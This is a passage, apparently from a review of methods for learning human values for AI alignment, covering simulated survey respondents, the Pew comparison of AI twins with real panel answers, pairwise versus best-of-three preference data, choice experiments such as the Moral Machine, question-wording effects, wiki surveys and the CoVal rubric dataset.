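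PRISM compares existing models, whereas Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, trained new ones on different groups' judgements. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany through Prolific. Each participant rated five answers to prompts about gender for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. Because each person gave 25 ratings, the researchers' statistical model included a separate term for each participant.

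Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did (27.9% in the abstract), and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not differences in the size of the rating.

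Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference by sex. Training on everyone's emotional awareness ratings raised emotional awareness by only 0.083, so the differences by politics and race were each more than half as large as the effect of training on everyone's ratings.

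Ali and colleagues' study shows that a developer who changes the mix of raters will get a measurably different model. It doesn't show that liberals or White people are better teachers of emotional awareness, because GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models. If its scores are closer to White liberals' judgements of emotional awareness, models trained on their ratings would score higher. The study found that its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts' judgements could lean the same way, depending on who they were. People within each group also disagreed a good deal.

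### Simulated respondents and the early claims for them

A simulated respondent is a language model prompted to answer a survey as a described person would. The simplest prompt lists facts about the person, such as age, occupation and political party, followed by the question. Researchers can add a life story, earlier survey answers or an interview transcript. They can also fine-tune the model on real survey data, as Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did in *AlignSurvey*. A simulated respondent modelled on one real person is often called a digital twin.

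*S²-MAS* (2026) describes early work in which Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short demographic backstories and compared its answers with survey respondents' answers, group by group. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) recounts later work on individuals, in which Park and colleagues used interviews to build simulations of 1,052 people. The simulations predicted the participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Another project, Twin-2K-500, reported 88% on the same kind of measure for simulations of more than 2,000 people.

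These ratios are less impressive than they sound, because many survey answers are easy to guess. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, a later version of the interview study, report that participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone was correct 59.3% of the time. A method that uses no information about the individual therefore scores 75% on this measure (59.3 / 79.5), and only the part of a score above that reflects information about the person.

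*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested the Twin-2K-500 twins in a large pre-registered study and found five distortions. The twins differed too little from one another, relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, had ideological biases and behaved more rationally than people do. The first distortion is probably the most damaging for learning values, because it hides disagreements among the public.

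### Pew's comparison of real and simulated answers

Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (September 2026) compares real people's answers with those of their simulated twins. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each twin was given the age, income, county, religious attendance, voting record and other details of a member of Pew's random-sample panel, plus 71 answers and traits from an earlier survey about politics. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, added observations about what the profile implied. The twin then answered one question at a time, in the same order as the person, with its earlier answers in the prompt. Because each twin matched a real respondent, the errors came from the simulation and not from the choice of people.

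Pew Research Center simulated 6,700 panel members with two language models, using a questionnaire from January 2026. Claude Opus 4.6's answers differed from the real percentages by 11.4 points on average, and GPT-5.1's by 13.3 points. On an evenly split yes/no question, random samples of only twelve and nine people, respectively, would have about the same average errors.

The two models also went wrong on different questions:

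| Percentage who say so | Real people | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69 | 70 | 100 |
| Most big issues facing the country have clear solutions | 56 | 25 | 57 |
| Their side in politics has been losing more often than winning | 63 | 63 | 100 |
| Abortion should be legal in all or most cases | 60 | 62 | 48 |
| They approve very strongly of Trump (2024 Trump voters) | 65 | 46 | 88 |

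Pew Research Center's *Appendix B* (2026) lists the questions on which each model came within five points of the human survey's result. The two lists hardly overlap, and neither model was reliably better on any topic. GPT-5.1 tended to choose the ends of scales, while Opus 4.6 tended to choose the middle. A pollster using GPT-5.1 would have described Republicans as fervent supporters of Trump, and one using Opus 4.6 would have found many more moderates. Neither pollster could have known which account to distrust without the human survey.

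Pew ran Opus 4.6 on two further surveys. Over nearly 300 questions, the average error was 12 points, and the error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of them. On nearly half the questions, no twins chose at least one of the answer options. In an example from Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 98% of twins answered that China gains more than the US from trade between them, 56 points above the real share. Views that were common within a group became almost universal among the twins. Their answers put the share of Democrats who think billionaires are bad for the country at 86%, when it was 45%. Similarly, a developer who put the business-plan case to such twins might find that nearly all of them chose B, asking the user first, when the real public splits three ways.

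The twins also answered factual questions correctly too often. When asked which right the First Amendment guarantees, 98% of them answered correctly, compared with 52% of real people, and they were about a quarter as likely to answer "not sure". Their answers also didn't change with events. According to Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026), Trump's approval fell from 37% in January to 34% in April, but was 46% among the twins both times. The twins' answers were close to those of real Democrats, whose views had hardly changed, but didn't reflect the decline among Republicans.

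### The defenders' case

There are fair objections to treating Pew's figures as final. Pew set its models to use little reasoning, and newer models than the ones it tested are now available. Most of its questions were about politics. It also asked the models to act as individuals, although earlier research suggests that models estimate overall percentages more accurately when asked for them directly. Pew accepts that newer models and better methods could reduce the errors.

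Morris, Leff and Enns are less hopeful in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* They describe one system, THESEUS, that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on Trump's approval but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. More data and bigger models did not help. They published this through Verasight, which sells surveys of people and so has an interest in showing that models can't replace them. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a model can learn what the public thinks about the president from published polls, but nobody has polled the public on how an assistant should treat a bad business plan.

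The best evidence for simulation is the current version of Park and colleagues' study, which uses the much newer Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of the 1,052 participants about their life story and views on society. Participants then completed surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers removed questions that overlapped with the material in the prompts and tested how well Opus 5.5 predicted the rest. In the last column below, 0% means doing only as well as guessing the most common answer, and 100% means matching people's own consistency.

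| How the answer was predicted | Correct | Progress from commonest answer to own retest |
|---|---|---|
| Sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Simulation from demographics | 60.4% | 5% |
| Simulation from interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Simulation from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 67% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

So demographic facts barely help predict an individual's answers, while a long interview helps a lot. A much shorter one also helps, since the simulation still got 67.1% right after the researchers deleted 80% of each transcript. The richer prompts also reduced the distortions. The spread of answers was 70% of the real spread with demographics alone and 87% with interviews and surveys, and the average error in a question's mean fell from 0.31 to 0.16 standard deviations. For an evenly split yes/no question, 0.16 standard deviations is eight percentage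 points, which is a smaller error than that of Pew's twins but still too large to show which answer is more popular when the split is close.

The results from the economic games are a more serious problem for anyone studying values. The interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the games, and predicting the average choice for everybody was as accurate as any of the prompted simulations. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews reveal the values people express but not how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake.

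It is also unclear how much the language model contributes. Gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method, reached 72.6% using demographics and survey answers, about the same as Opus 5.5. The trees had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question being predicted, and Opus 5.5 didn't need those answers. The language model's advantage is therefore on questions that nobody has answered yet, but for those questions there are no answers to check its predictions against.

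### Where simulation is worth using

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, ran the test closest to how assistants are trained. They brought back 530 participants from PRISM, had each of them talk to four language models without knowing which was which, and had GPT-4o repeat the experiment playing each participant. The simulation ranked the four models correctly overall, but it predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own consistency would allow. It also chose different topics from the participants and was more swayed by an answer's position on the screen. GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer one might do better on individuals.

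This supports using simulated respondents for rough screening. A developer with fifty versions of an assistant can use them to discard the worst forty and ask people about the other ten, provided that the versions differ greatly and the choice doesn't depend on any group's particular needs. Simulation also seems reasonable for testing a questionnaire, because a confused reply may reveal a badly worded question before anyone pays for answers.

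Researchers shouldn't use simulations to decide how many people an experiment needs. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, even the simulations based on interviews and surveys exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. Because the required sample size varies with the inverse square of the effect size, a study planned around an effect exaggerated that much would recruit about a twenty-fourth of the people it needs.

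A more ambitious use of simulation combines it with a survey. Researchers ask a random sample of people, compare their answers with the simulated ones, and use the average gap to correct a much larger set of simulated answers. This removes the simulation's bias if the human sample is sound. It can also reduce the number of people needed, at best by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between real and simulated answers. Suppose the simulation gets 75% of answers right on an evenly split yes/no question, roughly the best accuracy in the interview study, and errs equally in both directions. The correlation is then 0.5, so the researchers would need 750 people instead of 1,000, but they would first have to interview a much larger number. That could be worthwhile for a panel whose members have already given interviews and will face hundreds of further questions, but hardly for a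 single survey.

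## Asking people to choose between particular cases

Researchers who question real people still have to choose the question's format. In the business-plan case, respondents could rate each option (A, warn the user; B, ask first; C, say nothing), compare two of them, rank all three or pick the best.

### Ratings, pairs and rankings

Ratings are the only one of these formats that can show that a respondent dislikes every option. Someone who scores three options 3, 2 and 1 out of 10 ranks them in the same order as someone who scores them 10, 9 and 8, but thinks much less of them. But people use scales differently, so one person's 7 may express the same opinion as another's 5. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting each person's average from their scores, but then the two respondents above look identical. Respondents can also avoid a hard choice by giving every option the same high score.

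A pairwise comparison makes people choose between two options, so they can't simply call every option good. In *Wiki surveys*, the sociologists Salganik and Levy (2012) see this as an advantage in planning, where there is too little money for every good idea. *Crowdsourced Adaptive Surveys* (2024) notes that pairs are less useful when several options can have the same weight and choosing one doesn't exclude another. Each comparison is quick, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly with the number of options, from 3 for three options to 45 for ten.

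A full ranking of ten answers covers all 45 pairs, but the respondent has to keep ten texts in mind. Most people know which answers they like best and worst but probably order the middle ones carelessly, and the researcher can't tell where the carelessness starts. Picking the best of three is a compromise. The respondent reads one more text than in a pairwise comparison and still makes only one choice, which shows that they prefer that answer to both of the others but not how those two compare.

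### What pairs cannot reveal

Suppose that in one town all six rankings of A, B and C are equally common. In another town, half the people rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pairwise comparison splits 50/50 in both towns, so a developer could not tell the towns apart even with a million comparisons. When people pick the best of the three, B gets a third of the votes in the first town and none in the second, where it is everyone's second choice.

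The towns differ in how preferences are correlated. In the second, people who like A most always like C least. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise data cannot determine such correlations, however many comparisons are collected. In the paper's model, each option's value varies across people according to a normal distribution, and the values of different options may be correlated. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise results.

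Best-of-three choices remove the ambiguity. The share of people who rank the options A, B, C is the share who prefer B to C minus the share who like B best. This is 50% − 33% = 17% in the first town and 50% − 0% = 50% in the second. Repeating the subtraction for the other orders gives the share of people who hold each ranking, and Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that these shares determine the averages and correlations. They describe best-of-three data as sufficient, but the subtraction also uses the pairwise shares, so a survey should collect both.

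The Bradley–Terry formula, extended to more than two options, leaves out correlations. It assumes that adding an option never changes the ratio between the shares of the others. Suppose the public is evenly split between A and C, and the developer adds a second version of the warning with slightly different wording. The formula gives all three options the same score and predicts that a third of people will choose each, which would mean two thirds want a warning when only half do.

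The practical gain is uncertain. In a simulation with strong correlations, where no option was better on average, a model trained on pairs predicted people's further choices correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. A model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On real sushi rankings from people who had ranked every item, the figures were 65% for pairs and 68% for best-of-three, compared with 66% for the standard formula. On film ratings, the model trained on best-of-three choices did about as well as the standard formula. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues did not test moral questions, where people's answers may well be more strongly correlated than their tastes in films.

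The proof also applies only to answers that researchers pool without tracking who gave them. If a researcher links one person's choice between A and B to the same person's choice between B and C, the second town's division is easy to see, because everyone there who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. A developer who already has millions of comparisons could therefore use respondents' identifiers to recover some of the correlations, although the usual method needs many answers from each person.

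### How a choice experiment works

None of these formats shows which details of the case led a respondent to choose A. In a choice experiment, researchers vary the details at random and measure how the choices change. For the business plan, they might vary whether the user asked for criticism or only for polishing, whether the likely loss is $2,000 or $50,000, and whether the assistant is 60% or 95% sure of its assessment. A computer sets each detail separately for each respondent, who then chooses between A (warning the user) and C (saying nothing).

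The three features make eight possible cases. The results below are invented, with 200 respondents for each case.

| User asked for criticism | Likely loss | Assistant's confidence | Chose to warn (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | $2,000 | 60% | 30% |
| No | $2,000 | 95% | 40% |
| No | $50,000 | 60% | 50% |
| No | $50,000 | 95% | 80% |
| Yes | $2,000 | 60% | 70% |
| Yes | $2,000 | 95% | 80% |
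| Yes | $50,000 | 60% | 80% |
| Yes | $50,000 | 95% | 90% |

To find the effect of asking for criticism, researchers average the four rows in which the user asked (80%) and subtract the average of the four in which the user did not (50%), which gives 30 percentage points. By the same method, the larger loss adds 20 points (75% − 55%) and greater confidence adds 15 (72.5% − 57.5%). Each estimate compares 800 people with 800 others, so its margin of error is about 5 points. Random assignment makes this subtraction valid. In records of real conversations, users with large loans might also be more likely to ask for criticism, and researchers could not then separate the two effects.

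These averages don't show that the effect of a larger loss depends on whether the user asked for criticism. When the user did not ask, the larger loss raises support for a warning by 30 points (from 35% to 65%), but when the user did ask, it adds only 10 (from 75% to 85%). Statisticians call this an interaction. It suggests a more useful rule than the averages do, that a large loss can justify a warning the user did not ask for. But the difference between the 30-point and 10-point effects has a margin of error of about 10 points, twice that of a single effect, so researchers would need four times as many people to measure the interaction as precisely.

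The average effects also depend on the mix of cases in the experiment. In half of the invented cases, the user asked for criticism. If only a tenth of real users ask for it, the average effect of a large loss is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 points instead of 20. A developer who reports one number for how much the public cares about losses should therefore use cases in realistic proportions or weight the results to match.

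### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known choice experiment on a moral question. Visitors to its website saw two pictures of what a self-driving car could do after its brakes failed, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one dilemma, the car could stay on course and kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it.

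The website varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more lives or fewer, women or men, young or old, lawful pedestrians or jaywalkers, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. Each session had thirteen dilemmas. The site went viral and collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Even this many decisions aren't enough to determine how all the details of a dilemma combine. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) counts more than 11,000 possible three-way interactions between features.

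Awad and colleagues estimated the effects of the factors in the same way as in the invented table. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing young characters was 49 percentage points higher than that of sparing old ones, so people spared the young in about three quarters of the dilemmas between the two. Preferences for women, the fit and people of high status were weaker but clear. Among the 492,921 visitors who also described themselves, no division by age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed the direction of any average preference.

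Answers differed more between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Pakistan, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. The Southern cluster also favoured women and the fit more strongly, but put less weight on sparing humans over pets. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers, and people in countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more between characters of high and low status.

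This variation makes it hard to turn the results into a policy. Awad and colleagues suggested that the three strongest preferences could be building blocks for discussions of machine ethics. But *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* points out that the ranking of preferences differs by region. In the Eastern cluster, sparing law-abiding people mattered more than sparing the young, and in the Southern cluster, sparing people of high status mattered nearly as much as sparing the young. If cars had to follow the strongest preferences, they would behave differently in different regions, and in some they would favour people of high status.

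### Objections to the Moral Machine

The respondents were volunteers, who are likely to be younger and keener on technology than the public. Awad and colleagues acknowledged this and wrote that policymakers should not treat the data as decisive. But they noted that the clusters match known cultural regions, and that countries more culturally distant from the United States gave answers that differed more from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). This is good evidence that the differences between countries are real, but it does little to show whether the percentages are right for any one country.

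Two critics, the psychologists Bigman and Gray (2020), provided stronger support in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They gave simplified versions of the dilemmas to US and UK samples that roughly matched the census, and found much the same preferences as in the Moral Machine. Self-selection therefore probably did not create the main results, at least in those two countries.

Bigman and Gray's main objection was to the forced choice. They gave a randomly chosen half of their respondents a third option, that the car should treat both groups equally. Among respondents who had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. In a further study, they reworded the third option to say that the car should decide whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted it to ignore gender. Respondents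 did not always choose the egalitarian answer, since 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

The two formats measure different things. "Treat equally" is an answer about the rule the car should follow, not about who should survive, because a car that ignores gender still has to hit someone. A person can consistently hope that the woman lives and object to a car designed to save her because she is a woman. Developers of AI systems write rules that apply to millions of cases, so Bigman and Gray's question is closer to what they need to know. Awad and colleagues began their reply by restating that policymakers would benefit from knowing citizens' preferences about such situations. They would, but a policymaker who saw only the forced choices would have wrongly concluded that most people want cars that discriminate by gender. The invented experiment has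 the same fault because it left out B, asking the user first.

Other critics doubt that the dilemmas are worth studying. The philosopher LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that using trolley-style problems to validate an algorithm misunderstands the purpose of philosophers' thought experiments. *Machine Ethics* objects that ethics is not a matter of imitating the majority, and cites the view that engineers should work out how to avoid killing anyone instead of whom to kill. Awad and colleagues had anticipated some of these objections, writing that society needs to agree on rules for such accidents however rare they are, and that public preferences should not necessarily be the main guide to policy.

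They also conceded that real cars can't determine with certainty how old a pedestrian is or who will die, but they left this uncertainty out to keep the experiment manageable. This is a serious gap for anyone copying the design, because an AI system nearly always has to act on a guess. For this reason, the business-plan experiment varies the assistant's confidence.

### How the question changes the answer

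Leaving out an option is one way a questionnaire can produce the preferences it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually detect such effects with a split sample, as Bigman and Gray did. They divide respondents at random, give each half a different version of the question and compare the answers. Detecting a difference of ten percentage points takes 388 people in each half, while detecting a difference of five takes about 1,565.

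Wording can change people's answers even when two questions mean the same thing. Rugg (1941), in *Experiments in Wording Questions: II*, reported that 46% of Americans thought the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, whereas 62% of a comparable sample thought it should not allow them. "Forbid" evidently sounds harsher. A developer could get a similar difference by asking some people whether to forbid an assistant to criticise a plan unasked, and others whether to allow it.

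People's answers also depend on what they have just considered. Hyman and Sheatsley (1950), in *The Current Status of American Public Opinion*, described a poll about whether the US should admit communist reporters and let them send back the news as they saw it. When this question came first, 36% said yes. When it followed a question about whether the Soviet Union should admit American reporters on the same terms, 73% said yes, presumably because refusing now looked unfair. Researchers can find such effects by randomising the order of questions and comparing the answers at each position.

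The order of the options also affects the results. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to C, but 10% of respondents always click the left-hand answer. A gets 73% if it is always on the left and 63% if it is always on the right. If researchers randomise the sides, A gets 68%. This stops the layout from favouring either option, but careless clicking still makes the majority look smaller than it is.

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read. In *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981), Schuman and Presser reported an experiment in which about 60% of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. In another random group, about 57% agreed with the opposite statement. The figures add up to 117%, so at least 17% of people would apparently have agreed with both. Reversing the statement for half the sample exposes this bias, and asking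 people to choose between the two statements largely avoids it. This is one good reason to ask people to make comparisons rather than endorse principles one at a time.

Respondents may also give opinions that they did not have before the question. Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues (1980), in *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs*, asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third of them took a position on it. Researchers can estimate how common this is by including an invented item or by offering half the sample a "no opinion" option. They can also repeat a comparison later in the same questionnaire with the sides swapped. If nearly half the respondents switch, they were probably guessing. (Changes over weeks or months are harder to interpret, because people may have had good reasons to change their minds.)

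Few people have ever considered how an assistant should treat a bad business plan, so many will answer on the spot. This is not a fault in itself, since the argument for learning from judgements assumes that people can judge such a case when they see it. But people who make up their minds while reading are probably more sensitive to wording and order.

A split sample can show that the wording affects the answers, but not which wording is right. There is no independent way to check whether 46% or 62% of Americans really opposed the speeches. Bigman and Gray argued for their version on the grounds that it offered an option most people wanted. Without such an argument, a developer should ask the question in several ways and train the system only on preferences that appear in every version. If the answer changes with the wording, it is safer to conclude that the public has no settled view.

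### Letting respondents write the options

Respondents usually choose from the list they are given, even if it omits their own answer. Salganik and Levy describe an experiment that asked people what they value in a job. Nearly everyone who was shown five possible answers picked one of them, but when people answered in their own words, nearly 60% gave an answer that was not on the list.

Salganik and Levy's remedy is the wiki survey, in which respondents vote on pairs of ideas and can add their own for later respondents to judge. In an early trial, the New York City Mayor's Office started with 25 ideas for a greener city. Over about four months, 1,436 people cast 31,893 votes and proposed 464 more ideas. They could vote as often as they liked, and could click "I can't decide" instead of choosing. A statistical model estimates how much each person values each idea, including those the person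 never saw. Each idea then gets a score from 0 to 100, which is the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to a randomly chosen idea.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) applied the method to AI. The non-profit recruited 1,000 Americans, matched to the census on age, gender, income and region, and asked them to vote on statements about what mattered most in making AI safe. It supplied 92 statements, and participants added another 44 that passed moderation. Participants wrote all of the top five. The top statement, with a score of 67, was that people should fully understand AI systems and that relying on something they don't understand is a huge concern. A call for sufficient regulation came second with 66, and a call to drop regulations and let AI "run wild" came last.

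If authorship made no difference, the chance that participants had written all of the top five statements would be about 0.3%. This suggests that the staff's list lacked something, though that may have been a matter of style as much as content. Participants' statements often combined several demands. One included fact-checking, detecting hate speech and planned violence, and refusing to answer harmful questions, and a voter could choose it for any of these. Another, which scored 64, was that AI should be used to help people and not hurt them, which hardly anyone would oppose. Such broad statements do well in pairwise voting but give a developer little guidance.

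The organisers also limited what participants could add. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, along with statements they could not act on, such as one that humanity should not be dabbling in AI at all. Nobody could vote for that view, so the survey could not show how many people shared it. Here a moderator created the same problem as the missing "neither" option. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider the results. It sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and joined six participants for a discussion.

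Few surveys about AI give respondents even this much influence over the questions. In *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI. In 38, participants gave no feedback during the survey's design, and 11 had no author from the countries studied. Fourteen claimed representative samples but used the term inconsistently. Tahaei and colleagues conclude that such surveys are prone to build Western assumptions into their questions, including into how they present ethical concepts.

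Among British health surveys that claimed to be nationally representative, one found that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another found 6%. The results for people of European background didn't differ in this way. A questionnaire can therefore work well for the majority and fail for a minority, and researchers who check only the overall figures won't notice. Split samples would reveal this only if they included enough people from each group to compare versions of the questionnaire within it.

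Tahaei and colleagues want researchers to write surveys with the communities they study. This would probably catch questions that make sense only to the researchers. But different communities may end up with different questions, and a developer can't directly compare the answers. A reasonable compromise is to give everyone the same core cases and let each community add its own.

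## Asking people for their reasons

Two respondents can both want the assistant to warn the user about the business plan, but for opposite reasons. One thinks adults should make their own decisions and need the facts to do so, while the other thinks the assistant should stop people from ruining themselves. If the user reads the warning and still asks for help with the loan application, the first respondent wants the assistant to help and the second wants it to refuse. If 60% of people chose the warning, any share of them, from none to all, might want the assistant to help with the loan, and a reward model trained only on the first question has no basis for predicting that share.

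Researchers could tell the two views apart by adding the loan application to the questionnaire, but only if they thought of it. Respondents who explain their choices can show researchers which cases to add.

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 dataset. A user writes "I have a flurk in my glooben!" and in both answers the assistant politely says that it doesn't understand. The annotator preferred the longer answer, and wrote that the shorter one seemed snarky because it told the user to rephrase the question in English. Without that explanation, someone might conclude from the choice that people like detail. A reward model trained to that conclusion would favour long answers everywhere, even snarky ones.

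### Whether preferences are the wrong target

Some critics think that developers should stop treating preferences as the target. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that preference rankings mix values with other influences. It gives the example of someone who puts career before family, whose ranking looks the same whether they are ambitious or giving in to other people's expectations. Rankings also hide what a disagreement is about. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, while another may want limits because some speech threatens people's dignity. The groups can debate these reasons, but a table of preferences leaves them out, so the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

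Economists have tried to correct measures of people's preferences by leaving out choices made while addicted or without full information. *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that someone must first decide what counts as addiction or full information, which takes a judgement about what is good for people. Even choosing the questions requires some theory of values. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether people value integrity has to know that keeping promises under pressure is a good test of it.

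Tan Zhi-Xuan, one of the main contributors to that paper, and three colleagues had already criticised preferences as a target for alignment in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). The four proposed aligning an AI system with standards suited to its social role and negotiated by the people affected. For the business plan, the question would then be what a good assistant owes the people it advises, and respondents' own tastes in answers would matter less.

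The critics are right about what choices leave out, but it is less clear that preferences can be replaced. People who negotiate the standards for an assistant will still have to rank candour against restraint, and that ranking is a preference, though a better-informed one. *Full-Stack Alignment* also proposes a structured way of representing values that would limit what can count as a value, much as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence. Somebody would have to set those limits, and the paper itself describes such models as still mostly theoretical.

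Another objection is that people may invent their reasons after choosing. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Similarly, an annotator might prefer an answer because it is long but say they chose it for its warmth.

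Researchers can check whether the reasons people give actually affected their choices by also running a choice experiment. If people say they want a warning because the user could lose a lot of money, but choose it as often for a loss of $2,000 as for one of $50,000, the size of the loss probably didn't affect their choices. The reason can still be useful, because someone who sees the mismatch might decide that the size of the loss ought to matter and change their choice. Developers want judgements that people would stand by, so a reason that a person still accepts after seeing what it implies can be a better guide than whatever caused the original choice.

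### Rating criteria as well as answers

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, whose name stands for "crowd-originated, values-aware rubrics", collects people's reasons in a form that a computer can score. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to judge answers to up to 20 invented prompts each on contested subjects. For each prompt, participants ranked four answers and then rated six criteria, such as "state a clear moral objection", from −10 to 10. The sign showed whether an answer should do this or avoid it, and the size showed how much the participant cared. Participants could also write and rate their own criteria, but nobody else saw these. The study also led OpenAI to change its Model Spec.

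Language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, which left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers released a full set and a core set. The full set includes all the remaining criteria, about 15 per prompt, even those that conflict with one another. For the core set, a language model, with human review, rewrote all the criteria as things to do, merged duplicates and selected up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per prompt. About 95% of prompts have four.

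In the full set, each criterion that an answer meets contributes its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. The total is then divided by the highest achievable score. These invented criteria for the business plan show how it works:

| Criterion (invented) | Average rating | Raters | Contribution if met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the plan's main risk | 6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
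| Ask before criticising | 10 | 1 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Question the author's competence | −4 | 16 | −4 × 2 = −8 |

The highest possible score is 12 + 10 = 22. An answer that names the risk but also questions the author's competence gets (12 − 8) / 22, or 18%. The fourth root gives individuals a lot of influence, since it takes 16 raters to double the weight of a criterion that one person wrote. This protects unusual opinions but also rewards anyone who gives their own idea a 10. For the core set, an answer's score is simply the share of the criteria it meets.

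The core set is easier to use but hides some disagreements. For example, one prompt asks about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to cover only those advantages, while others wanted it to discuss the effects on women. As with the business plan, the dispute was about whether to tell users something they didn't ask for. The core set requires the answer to mention gender equality and omits the request to keep to the question.

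Its criteria aren't always compatible either. For a parent who wants help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one core criterion calls for a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another calls for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Hitzig and colleagues show two GPT-5 answers that both got full marks on both criteria, although many parents would not call the second one neutral. Still, a reader can see the problem, remove a criterion and recalculate the scores, which nobody can do with an ordinary reward model.

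### Why CoVal predicts crowds better than individuals

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part before. Participants ranked three answers to each prompt: the original favourite, a version rewritten to meet more of the crowd's criteria, and a version rewritten to be more helpful and clear in general. Individual participants preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60% of comparisons. When the researchers averaged everyone's rankings into a crowd ranking for each prompt, scores from the full set ordered 75% of pairs the same way as the crowd, and scores from the core set ordered 76%.

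The figures differ because a single score can't match people who disagree, while averaging removes much of the disagreement from the crowd's ranking. Suppose every pair of answers splits people 72 to 28. A score that picks the majority's favourite three times in four would agree with the crowd on 75% of pairs, but with only

0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 28% = 61%

of individual choices, close to the result in the study. So the 60% doesn't by itself show that the criteria are poor, and the 75% doesn't show that three quarters of people would be happy with the winning answer.

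The criteria did less well on the original study's four answers per prompt. The full set's scores agreed with the crowd on only 61% of pairs and the core set's on 58%, even though the same people had written and rated the criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the two studies used different kinds of answers and are hard to compare. But that difference may explain the result. The original four answers represented different points of view, whereas the later three were versions of one popular answer. The criteria may be good at recognising improvements to an answer but much worse at predicting which side people will take, which is what a developer most needs to know about contested questions.

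### Interviews and the moral graph

A list of criteria doesn't show which should take priority when two of them conflict. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out by interviewing people and then asking them to compare one another's values. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second check expresses a value.

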